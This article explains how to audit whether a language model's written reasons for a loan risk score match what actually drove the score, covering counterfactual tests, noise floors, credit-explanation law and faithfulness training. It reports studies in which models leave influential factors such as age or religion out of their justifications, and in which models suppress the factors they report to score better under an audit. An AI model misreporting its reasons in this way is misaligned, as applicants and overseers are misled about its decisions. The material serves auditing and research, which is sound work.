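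These results are compatible. Barez and colleagues would have to call the justification unfaithful if six points were enough to make age a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava could call it incomplete but otherwise correct. Both groups would expect the same scores from the same experiments, so further measurements of this model wouldn't settle whether to call the justification unfaithful or incomplete.

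The wording of the justification matters more. If it said that the score rested "only on payment history, debt and employment", it would be false rather than incomplete. The three sentences don't claim this, but a reader may well assume it.

How useful each result is depends on what the reader needs it for. An applicant who wants to lower her score can rely on the advice to reduce her debt, but a compliance officer can't use the same text to rule out age discrimination, however well it did on the first two tests.

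### When hints stop working

An omission test needs a factor that changes the model's answer. If the model ignores a planted hint, there is no influence for its reasoning to mention, so researchers drop the case. As models become harder to mislead, hint tests have fewer usable cases, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls a "vanishing signal problem". The paper quotes Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

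Suppose researchers plant hints in 500 questions and measure how often the model mentions a hint when it follows one. If 40% of the answers follow the hint, they have 200 cases, and a mention rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If only 2% do, they have 10 cases, and the margin grows to about 26 points. The model would probably also be unusually unsure on those 10 questions, so they might be a poor guide to its other answers.

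Hints still changed roughly a third of the answers from open models in early 2026, when Young found 10,276 influenced answers from about 30,000 hinted prompts. The argument also applies less to ratings, because the lender doesn't need to trick the model. A score can move by six points with age even if the model would never copy a suggested answer. Kraishan also found that irrelevant numbers shifted the answers of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If a factor stops affecting the score, a justification that leaves it out is correct, but that isn't evidence that the model would have disclosed the factor's influence.

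Prediction tests avoid the problem because relevant changes, such as a different income, should affect even a very capable model. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe their measure as an average, which may not give enough assurance where a single failure is dangerous. They also leave open whether explanations would be as useful if a model had a reason to misreport its decisions.

### Faithfulness and efficiency

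*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) proposes separately measuring whether each reasoning step depends on the earlier steps that logically support it and whether that dependence contributes to the answer.

Suppose the loan reasoning contains three sentences: debts take 43 percent of income, the applicant has had the same job for six years, and the debts leave little room for a new loan. The last sentence logically needs only the one about debts. A capable language model first maps these connections. The researchers then compute how the probabilities of the words in the last sentence change as the model sees more of the earlier text:

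- D₂ is the change from adding the supporting sentence to the application.
- D₁ is the further change from adding the other earlier sentence, about her job.

The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). If D₁ is 0.1 and D₂ is 0.9, then 10% of the dependence comes from text that the stated logic doesn't use. The researchers add up these quantities over all the steps and the answer. Inefficiency is the share of the total from steps that don't lead to the answer, such as a digression on the cost of home repairs. Reasoning can therefore be faithful but inefficient, if the model really follows a digression, or efficient but unfaithful.

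Researchers tested the measure on five open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions that require several facts. In one check, they gave Qwen3-30B the answer and told it not to reveal that it had it. The unfaithful share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency on the first set from 35.6% to 17.7%.

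#### The link with uncertainty

The unfaithful share for the final answer was higher when the model was less certain of that answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. The unfaithful share for the reasoning as a whole was not clearly linked to uncertainty.

Part of this link may come from how D₁ is calculated. If a model is almost certain of one answer with or without the extra sentences, those sentences can't change its probabilities much, so D₁ has to be small. D₁ can be larger when the model is uncertain. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different test. In their initial experiments, explanations helped readers more when the model stated higher confidence. A lender might therefore be more careful with justifications for applications whose scores vary widely between runs, though neither study tested risk scores.

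Tests disagree on whether unfaithful reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link, but in the human-labeled collection that Angdembay and colleagues analyzed, 69% of the unfaithful texts accompanied wrong answers. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels. The two studies also defined unfaithfulness differently.

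The lender would still need an omission test as well as the new measure. That measure includes the full application at every stage, so it captures how the model uses its earlier sentences, not how it uses the application. If age raised the score directly, the six points it added would count toward neither D₁ nor D₂.

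## How would one audit a risk-rating model, step by step?

A lender can use one experiment to test whether the written reasons misstate a factor's weight or leave it out, by changing each factor in many applications and comparing the shifts in the score with the reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most similar published audit, which tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion instead of the majority one. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

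Those models only approved or rejected loans. The procedure below adapts the method to scores, and all the results for the lender are invented.

### 1. Fix the prompt and settings

The lender should audit the exact model version, prompt and settings it uses for real applicants, including whether the reasons or the number comes first. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, had GPT-5.5 predict which households would redeem a coupon. Its ROC-AUC was 0.824 when it gave the number first and 0.810 when it wrote its reasons first. The difference was often larger for open models fine-tuned on shopping data. The researchers therefore suggest taking predictions from a reply without reasons and showing users reasons from a separate reply. A lender that does this has to audit the two replies together, because the displayed reasons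 played no part in producing the score.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against removing randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the most probable token, because this changes the behavior under study. Suppose a model normally gives either 70 or 75. It gives 75 in 55% of runs when the applicant is 29 and in 45% when she is 49, so age moves the average by half a point. At temperature 0, the scores would be 75 and 70, and the effect of age would appear ten times as large.

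Hosted models' outputs can still vary at temperature 0, as in the triage study. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a 2026 study, attributes this partly to servers processing requests in batches. Some models don't allow temperature 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13%.

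### 2. Choose the changes

Suppose the application form has ten factors: age, income, debt payments, missed payments, job tenure, postal code, number of credit accounts, and the loan's amount, length and purpose. The lender should test all ten, because testing only the factors named in the justifications can't reveal omissions and could reward the model for leaving factors out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when auditors mostly check the factors a model reports as important, the model can score better by reporting fewer. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, commercial models switched between reporting factors honestly and suppressing them as the audit rule changed.

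Each change should be large enough to matter but still realistic, which an auditor can judge from the range of values in past applications. In the LendingClub data that AlMarri and colleagues used, the middle 98% of loans ran from $1,600 to $35,000, and the middle 98% of borrowers had 3 to 27 open accounts.

The lender should treat fields that depend on each other as one factor and change them together. A loan record in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) lists a $25,000 loan, 60 payments, an interest rate of 21.7% and a monthly payment of $686.80, so changing only the amount would make the payment wrong. The dataset in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) includes both income and the loan as a share of income, so changing income alone would create a contradiction. The lender should also avoid creating impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old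 with six years at the same employer.

Finally, each application needs a control version with an edit that doesn't change the meaning, such as "six years" instead of "6 years". Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, but also 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. Rerunning the same prompt would not have shown that rewording alone changes answers almost as often. In another experiment, with two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between reruns, but only 2 of those 14 were larger than the effect of rewording.

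The harmless edit should change about as much text as the real one, because longer rewordings changed more answers. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) instead replaces random words with others of equal length as its control. That is a poor choice for a loan form, where a random word may carry important information. Even careful rewording can alter the meaning slightly, so a factor that changes no more answers than the control may still have a small effect.

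### 3. Run every version several times

The lender takes 200 past applications, makes ten changed versions of each, and runs every version five times, in separate conversations:

200 × 11 × 5 = 11,000 calls

The control versions add another 1,000. Sending the calls in random order keeps an unannounced model update from affecting only some of the factors.

The repeated runs provide the noise floor. Suppose scores for identical text vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard deviation of

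4 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 2.5 points

If the lender counts any difference of at least 5 points as a shift, its threshold is about two standard deviations. Chance alone would make about 5% of pairs, or about 100 of the 2,000, reach that threshold. If 300 pairs reach it, up to a third of them may be noise.

Those false shifts inflate the omission rate. Suppose 200 of the 300 shifts are real, and half of their justifications mention the factor. The other 100 involve factors that had no effect, and only 10% of their justifications mention the factor. The measured omission rate is (100 + 90) / 300, or 63%, although the rate for real shifts is 50%. The model looks less faithful because its justifications correctly left out factors that had no effect.

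Running the original applications more times is the remedy that needs the fewest extra calls, because all ten pairs from an applicant use the same original. With 20 runs of each original and five of each changed version, the main experiment takes 14,000 calls. The standard deviation of a difference falls to 4 × √(1/20 + 1/5) = 2 points, and only about 25 pairs would pass by chance.

Alternatively, the lender can rerun both versions in every pair that passed. Only about 5% of the false shifts would pass again, but about half of the real shifts close to 5 points would fail. The lender should estimate each shift's size from the new runs alone, because chance inflated many of the shifts that passed the first time.

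Pairs that share an original also have correlated errors. If the original's average score is 3 points too high, all ten changed versions will seem to lower the score by an extra 3 points. The 2,000 pairs therefore contain less information than 2,000 independent pairs would. Miller recommends standard errors that account for this clustering, and on one real benchmark they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. The lender needs these standard errors for any figure that pools several factors, such as the overall omission rate.

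For a single factor, each applicant contributes only one pair, so the ordinary formula for the standard error works. With run-to-run noise alone, the average shift over 200 applicants has a standard error of 2.5 / √200, or about 0.2 points. The lender can therefore detect an average effect of 1 point, which would be too small to detect in a single pair.

### 4. Code the reasons without seeing the shifts

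Next, coders read the 1,000 justifications for the original applications. For each factor, they record whether the text gives it as a reason, whether the text says it raises or lowers the risk, and whether the text calls it the main reason or a minor one. Coders shouldn't know which factors moved the score, because if they knew that age mattered, they might read a vague phrase such as "early in her career" as a mention of age.

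The lender should write down its counting rule beforehand, since the rule can change the result a lot. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count a reply that merely repeats a factor, but they do count one that dismisses it, such as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A lender would do better to record dismissals separately, because calling age irrelevant when it moves the score by six points makes the justification false rather than incomplete.

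Two people should code the same 100 or so replies to check that the rule is clear. The two annotators in *Biases in the Blind Spot* had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.737. The best language models agreed with the human labels at 0.79, so a model can probably code the rest. However, the model used in the paper's audit agreed at only 0.67 and tended to find mentions that people didn't, which would hide omissions.

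### 5. Compare the shifts with the reasons

The lender can now compare the two sets of results. The table shows invented results for six of the ten factors. Where a change was impossible, such as making a 30-year-old 20 years younger, the lender made the opposite change and reversed the sign of the result.

| Change | Average shift in score | Text gives factor as a reason | Direction right when given | Text calls it the main reason |
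|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more missed payments | +16 | 95% | 100% | 70% |
| $500 more in monthly debt payments | +9 | 91% | 99% | 24% |
| 20 years younger | +6 | 10% | 95% | 0% |
| Five fewer years in the job | +3 | 68% | 98% | 2% |
| Loan for medical bills, not home repairs | +0.3 | 24% | – | 0% |
| Postal code in a poorer area | +0.2 | 0% | – | 0% |

Age moves the score twice as far as job tenure does, but the justifications cite it only about a seventh as often. Nearly a quarter of the justifications cite loan purpose, although it has almost no effect on the score.

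The size of each effect depends on the change the lender chose. If the lender had instead added half a missed payment's worth of risk and $1,000 of debt, missed payments would have ranked below debt. The ranking therefore applies only to changes of the sizes the lender tested.

Each average shift also needs a margin of error. If the 200 age shifts have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the 95% margin for their average is 1.96 × 5.6 / √200, or about 0.8 points. With ten factors, one may pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the lender can divide the 5% by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues do.

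A statistically significant shift can still be too small to matter. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps single details in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, warns about effect sizes that divide the average shift by its spread. If a model shifts every respondent's answer by nearly the same tiny amount, the spread is close to zero and the effect size is huge. Reporting the average shift in points avoids this problem.

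Before trusting an audit that finds no problem, the lender should check that the audit can find one. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. Their method detected 85% of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. The lender could tell a copy of its model to add six points for applicants under 30 without mentioning age. If the audit misses this, its failure to find a problem in the real model is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

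### Round numbers and the ends of the scale

Models rarely use all of a 0–100 scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how confident they were in their answers. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 different values. These were confidence ratings at temperature 0, but risk scores may well cluster the same way.

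Clustered scores change the calculation above. If every score is a multiple of 5, the difference between two five-run averages is always a whole number, and many differences are exactly 5. Roughly 150 pairs would then count as shifts by chance if the rule is "at least 5 points", and about 60 if it is "more than 5 points". The lender should choose one rule in advance and check it against reruns of unchanged applications.

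Clustering on round numbers can also hide a real effect. When a model gives an applicant the same number on every run, extra runs don't help, but averaging over many applicants does, because some will be close to the point where the model switches from 70 to 75. An unusual scale probably won't help, since Dai and Wang's models still tended to give round numbers on ranges such as 0–73. A 0–20 scale did make confidence a better guide to which answers were right, but a lender that switches scales has changed its prompt and needs to audit the new version.

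Near the ends of the scale, differences in points become misleading. An applicant who scores 3 can't fall by 5, however favorable the change. If the score is a probability of default, the lender can use log-odds, as Cristofor and colleagues did for preeclampsia. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about nine times as large as a rise from 50% to 52%.

Log-odds can also reveal effects that don't show up in a model's decisions. Yang, Levy and colleagues found that changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5. This almost never changed the answer, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. For a lender, a drop of 0.5 in log-odds would lower a 50% risk to 38%, but a 95% risk only to 92%.

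The lender can report results in both points and log-odds. Before converting to log-odds, it has to adjust scores of exactly 0 or 100, for example to 0.5 and 99.5, because their log-odds are infinite. If the prompt asks for a risk score without defining it as a probability, points are easier to defend.

### Factors that act together

An audit that changes one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together. Young and Matthews tested Gemini-3-Flash on emergency triage. When they changed both the patient's first name and gender, the model rated the woman less urgent 1.34 times as often as the man. When they changed only the word for the patient's gender, the ratio was 1.00, so that test alone would have found no bias in either direction. They ran the two tests on different hosting services, which may explain part of the difference.

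The lender can test a few pairs of changes that are likely to interact, such as debt with missed payments, or age with job tenure. Each pair takes 1,000 calls. If the two changes together move the score by much more or less than the sum of their separate shifts, the single-factor table is incomplete. Testing all 45 pairs would take 45,000 calls, and testing every combination of the ten changes would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of each application, or about a million calls.

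### When the prompt changes

An audit applies only to the prompt it tested. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant for the probability that each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain would die in the hospital. They used four prompts, each giving the same 18 facts about the patient. The table shows how many patients the model would have classified as likely to die, using a cutoff of 50%.

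| Prompt | Survivors classified as likely to die | Deaths classified as likely to die | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 97% | 0.874 |
| With example patients | 62% | 99% | 0.861 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 35% | 90% | 0.868 |
| Examples and reasoning | 33% | 90% | 0.864 |

The ROC-AUC hardly changed, so every prompt separated the patients who died from the survivors about equally well. But the probabilities changed a lot. Between the second and fourth prompts, the number of survivors above the cutoff changed by about 100, out of 349. A lender that refuses everyone above a fixed score could see a similar change in refusals after editing its prompt, even though the model is no better or worse at ranking applicants.

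The examples were all patients who had died, which may have pushed the probabilities up. The plain and step-by-step prompts give a fairer comparison, and the gap between them is smaller. Kuo and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, with all the patients in a single batch. A chance choice early in a reply could have affected the whole column of numbers, so some of the differences may be noise.

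The model's stated priorities also varied with the prompt. Kuo and colleagues asked it to rank the 18 facts by importance and compared each ranking with SHAP values. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47. But the SHAP values came from a separate statistical model trained on patient outcomes, so they show which facts predicted death in these hospitals. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the rankings are faithful to what influenced GPT-5.3's ratings. Each prompt produced only one ranking, so it is also unclear how much the rankings would have varied under the same prompt.

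In a much larger set of results, Young and Matthews found that when models were told to ignore demographics, the share of gender-swapped pairs with different triage levels rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. The increase may come from gender or from less stable ratings. Either way, an auditor who added such an instruction could not safely rely on the noise floor and shifts measured with the old prompt.

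After each change to the prompt or model, the lender can repeat the audit on 50 applications. This smaller audit takes 2,750 calls and can detect average shifts of about 1 point if the effects are similar across applicants. If the results differ from the original audit, the lender should run the full audit again.

### What the audit can certify

The finished audit supports a statement such as "With this model and prompt, and for applicants like these, being 20 years younger raises the score by 6 points on average, give or take 0.8, and 90% of justifications do not give age as a reason." If the margin for postal code is 0.4 points, the lender can also say that moving to a poorer area probably raises the average score by no more than about 0.6. Opposite effects in different groups could still cancel out in that average, so the lender should check important groups separately.

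The audit covers only the factors and values that the lender tested. Because it measures averages, it also can't be used to confirm that the model's written justification explains one applicant's rating of 72.

The audit also can't show whether age influenced the rating before the model began its reasoning or during it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses only inputs and outputs, can't identify the exact causal route. To investigate that route, the lender would need the model's activations, which commercial providers generally don't give customers. The lender could run probes and similar tests on a model with downloadable weights, but the results would describe that model, not the commercial one.

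## Can a rating be built so that its stated reasons produce it?

An audit finds a mismatch between a score and its reasons only after the lender has built the system. The lender could instead try to prevent the mismatch by building a system in which the reasons determine the score. One motive is that the law often requires lenders to give rejected applicants accurate reasons.

### What the law requires

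In the United States, a lender's duty to explain a refusal comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, uses to apply the Act. The lender can send its reasons with the refusal. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the lender can instead tell the applicant she has 60 days to ask for them, and must then answer within 30 days. Compliance Alliance, which advises banks, notes that the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe" what the lender considered. "Your risk score was 72" would not be enough, because failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a reason under the regulation.

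The CFPB's official commentary adds that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these duties to lenders that use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, but the regulation itself requires lenders to give reasons.

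The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender measures this when it changes one detail of an application.

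The EU's AI Act also treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the original text, this right applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a lender should check the amended dates.

A generated justification could meet the US duty, but only if it is accurate. The justification for the score of 72 has the right form because it names missed payments and debt. In the lender's earlier tests on this application, both moved the average score much further than age did, which supports them as the principal reasons. But age still had an effect, and a better-written notice couldn't fix that, because the same Act restricts lenders' use of age.

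### Scoring the model's claims with a fixed rule

One way to tie the score to the reasons is to have the language model write claims about the application, then use a fixed rule to convert those claims into points. The table shows how this could work for the loan if the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50.

| Claim | Level chosen by the model | Points | Average for applicants just approved | Difference |
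|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Missed payments | Two | +20 | +4 | +16 |
| Debt burden | Heavy | +15 | +6 | +9 |
| Job tenure | Long | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | | 72 | 49 | +23 |

These reasons produce the number, and anyone can redo the sum. The last column compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, a method the CFPB's commentary accepts for identifying the principal reasons. Missed payments come first and debt second.

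The judgment behind each claim is less transparent than the arithmetic. Suppose heavy debt adds 15 points and moderate debt adds 8. If the model calls the same debts heavy in 90% of runs when the applicant is 29 but in only 40% when she is 49, age changes the average score by 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 points, even though the table has no row for age.

The lender could prevent this by defining heavy debt as more than 40 percent of income, but then ordinary software could apply the definition without a language model. The model is most useful for claims that take reading and judgment, such as whether a hospital stay described in a letter excuses a missed payment, but those claims are also the hardest to check.

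#### The cost in accuracy

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested this design on malware. Language models had to decide whether program files were malicious from evidence such as the text they contain and the system functions they call. In one version, the model gave a verdict directly. In the other, it listed claims, each with one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5. A rule then added up

category weight × severity multiplier

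over all the claims. A claim that the program arranges to restart with the computer, for example, has a weight of 2.0. A severity of 4 multiplies this by 1.25, so the claim adds 2.5 points. Signs that a file is harmless, such as a trusted signature, subtract points.

Six models judged 1,195 files both with direct verdicts and with claims. Direct verdicts were more accurate for all six. The gap ranged from 3.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (89.8% with direct verdicts and 86.1% with claims) to 20.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (94.0% and 73.1%). But Gemma3-27B, which was not one of the six and which its provider has since withdrawn, did 16.3 points better with claims, apparently because its direct verdicts raised so many false alarms.

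The rule may account for part of the loss in accuracy. Choi set the category weights by hand and used data only to choose the cutoffs between verdicts. Direct verdicts still did better when the best cutoff was chosen in hindsight, but Choi didn't test weights fitted to data. Lenders normally fit a scorecard's weights to past repayments, so their scorecards might lose less accuracy.

The fixed rule did not make verdicts more stable either. GLM-5.2 judged 30 Windows files ten times each. The decision whether to raise an alert was the same in all ten runs for 27 files when the model gave its verdict directly, but for only 19 when the rule derived the verdict from the model's claims. The rule always gives the same total for the same claims, but the model's claims changed from run to run.

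The main benefit was being able to recalculate the scores later. Choi reproduced all 9,456 archived verdicts exactly from stored claims, including those from two models that were no longer available. Applying a different scoring rule to the same claims gave the same label in only 49.5% of cases, which shows how much the result depends on whoever writes the rule. A lender could use stored claims to see how a new points table would have changed past decisions, without running the model again.

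### Narrating a conventional risk model

A lender can also keep the language model out of the decision. A conventional risk model, trained on past loans, calculates the chance of default. SHAP values divide that number among the factors, and the language model describes those values in prose. The text can't affect the number, and the lender can check the text against the SHAP values, which show whether each factor raised or lowered the number.

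This design doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, from August 2026, compared several risk models on 6,517 loan applications, of which 1,422 ended in default. A combination of five models caught 1,058 of the defaults and wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers. Logistic regression, which works much like a points table with fitted weights, caught 949 and wrongly flagged 570. The design is less flexible, though, because a conventional model needs thousands of past loans with known outcomes and can't easily use a letter about a hospital stay.

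#### An audited narrative

The same study checked a narrative about an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The risk model estimated a 94% chance of default. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters received the four main factors, along with whether each raised or lowered the risk, and wrote the narrative.

The narrative listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans as factors that raised the risk. According to the risk model's values, age, income and the venture had lowered it, so the narrative was wrong about the direction of three of the four factors. It also left out the loan size, which had raised the risk about three times as much as the next factor. The researchers checked only this one narrative, so they caution against treating the result as an error rate.

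They suggest that the language model's general beliefs about credit overrode the values it received. That could explain the claim about the venture, but not the one about income, because the usual belief is that a high income makes a loan safer. A simpler explanation is that the model had to justify a high risk and treated every factor it named as a cause. The values are also uncertain. They are averages of results from two methods that ranked the factors quite differently, and the averaging step, as described in the paper, discards signs, so it is unclear where the directions in the prompt came from.

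Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness with larger models. They used mortgage data from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys home loans, and had three language models, including Gemini 2.5, explain the predictions of several risk models. The narratives reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about whether each raised or lowered the risk. How well a narrative matched the evidence depended more on the risk model and the form of the evidence than on which language model wrote it, so using a better language model may not solve the problem.

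The language model needs to receive the values. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* reports that when language models had to rank the factors themselves, their rankings generally matched the risk model's poorly.

#### Checking the text

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* recommends three automatic checks before anyone reads a narrative:

- Every factor it names is on the list that the language model received.
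- Every direction matches the list.
- The largest factor appears.

If a narrative fails, the lender can send a fixed sentence instead, such as "Your two missed payments raised your risk score." For a form with ten factors, fixed sentences may work well enough that the lender doesn't need the language model.

A narrative that passes these checks matches the SHAP values, but the values can still mislead. In the August study, a record of earlier default ranked only sixteenth of seventeen factors because the loan grade already reflected it. A narrative that matched the values would cite the grade and omit the default, so the applicant wouldn't learn that the default had helped lower her grade.

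Some systems don't use true SHAP values. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) predicted which surgical patients would have poor pain control, and calculated each factor's contribution by scrambling that factor alone. When factors act together, as in the earlier example of debt and late payments, these contributions may not add up to the prediction, so a language model could describe them perfectly and still give the wrong weights.

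The narrator can also introduce a bias that the risk model doesn't have. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that a coherent narrative requires details from the applicant's profile as well as SHAP values, and those details can hint at characteristics such as ethnicity. Two applicants with the same score and SHAP values could then receive different explanations, perhaps only one of which includes useful advice. Checking the factors and their directions would not detect this.

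### Training a model to explain itself better

A lender that wants the flexibility of an ordinary language model could instead use one trained to give more faithful reasons. Training can't guarantee that any particular reason is faithful, but it might make faithful ones more common.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which a reader can predict their other answers, the property that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured. They added a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a two-option question and recorded the model's answers with and without it. A second language model read the reasoning written with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the training favored the rewritten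 reasoning over the original. Unlike the training on self-reported weights described earlier, this method doesn't require anyone to know the model's weights, because the model's answers with and without the cue show whether it mattered.

Training made the effects of planted cues much easier to detect. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a reader of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected 12% of the cue's effects before training and 87% afterward, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the trained model argued for one answer and then wrote that it would change its response to match the user's view. The training makes this deference visible but doesn't prevent it. A loan model trained this way might still add six points for youth, but its written reasoning would show that it had.

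#### Does the gain carry over?

The improvement carried over to new cues and to question sets not used in training, but the training helped little with cues that argued against an answer. Hase and Potts scored models on a scale that combines detecting real effects with avoiding false alarms. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

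Ordinary changes to a question resemble the lender's problem more closely than planted cues do, since nobody plants a cue in a loan application. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary changes, such as asking which item is least common instead of most common. The reader's accuracy at predicting the model's answers rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets of questions, it rose because the answers became easier to predict, not because the model's reasoning became more informative. Training on planted cues did not help with ordinary changes, nor did training on ordinary changes help with planted cues. The training usually reduced the models' own accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

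A model can therefore become easier to predict without explaining itself any better. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes a similar training goal, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That model could explain itself perfectly, but its rule would be bad. Similarly, a loan model rewarded only for being predictable might learn to score everyone on missed payments alone.

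Training on more varied cases generalized better to new cases. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising replies, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behavior. Both models improved on conversations from a new source and on planted hints, neither of which was in the training data.

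However, this kind of question already names the factor, so the lender would have to suspect age before asking about it, and could then change the age and run the application again. An explanation written from scratch would be more useful because it could reveal a factor that nobody had suspected. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write such explanations. The larger model became better at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. On other behaviors, the explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behavior but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

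The training also produced no evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself. In a test with two models of 8 billion parameters, each predicted the other's behavior as accurately as its own after training on the same data. A lender might therefore get equally accurate predictions by training a separate model to predict the one it uses.

Neither study tested ratings. Hase and Potts used questions with two possible answers, and Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed a behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. A six-point shift in a loan score is a much subtler effect to report.

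### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A score can be wrong even when the stated reasons produce it. A points table can add up correctly and still overestimate the risk, so a loan officer needs to be able to notice a bad score. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people notice errors in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and saw one kind of explanation or none, with 25 people in each group.

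| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are correct, but their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the chain of thought accepted more correct answers but did not accept more wrong ones. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted wrong answers 3.8 percentage points more often than those who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of up to about 14 points could easily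 arise by chance. The 7.3-point improvement from showing both sides is also within that range.

The study's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% with no explanation to between 40.9% and 43.9% with one. So the results don't show that explanations made people more gullible. They do show that explanations did little to help people reject wrong answers, since people still accepted about half of the wrong answers with every kind of explanation.

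People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after DeepSeek-R1 answered. When people rated a chain of thought as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgments were right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they rated it as unhelpful.

Loan officers know more about lending than these participants knew about the exam problems, so they may do better. A lender can test this by giving its officers past applications with known outcomes, including some whose scores turned out to be badly wrong. It can then compare how often the officers reject the wrong scores when they see no reasons, the usual justification, or arguments on both sides.
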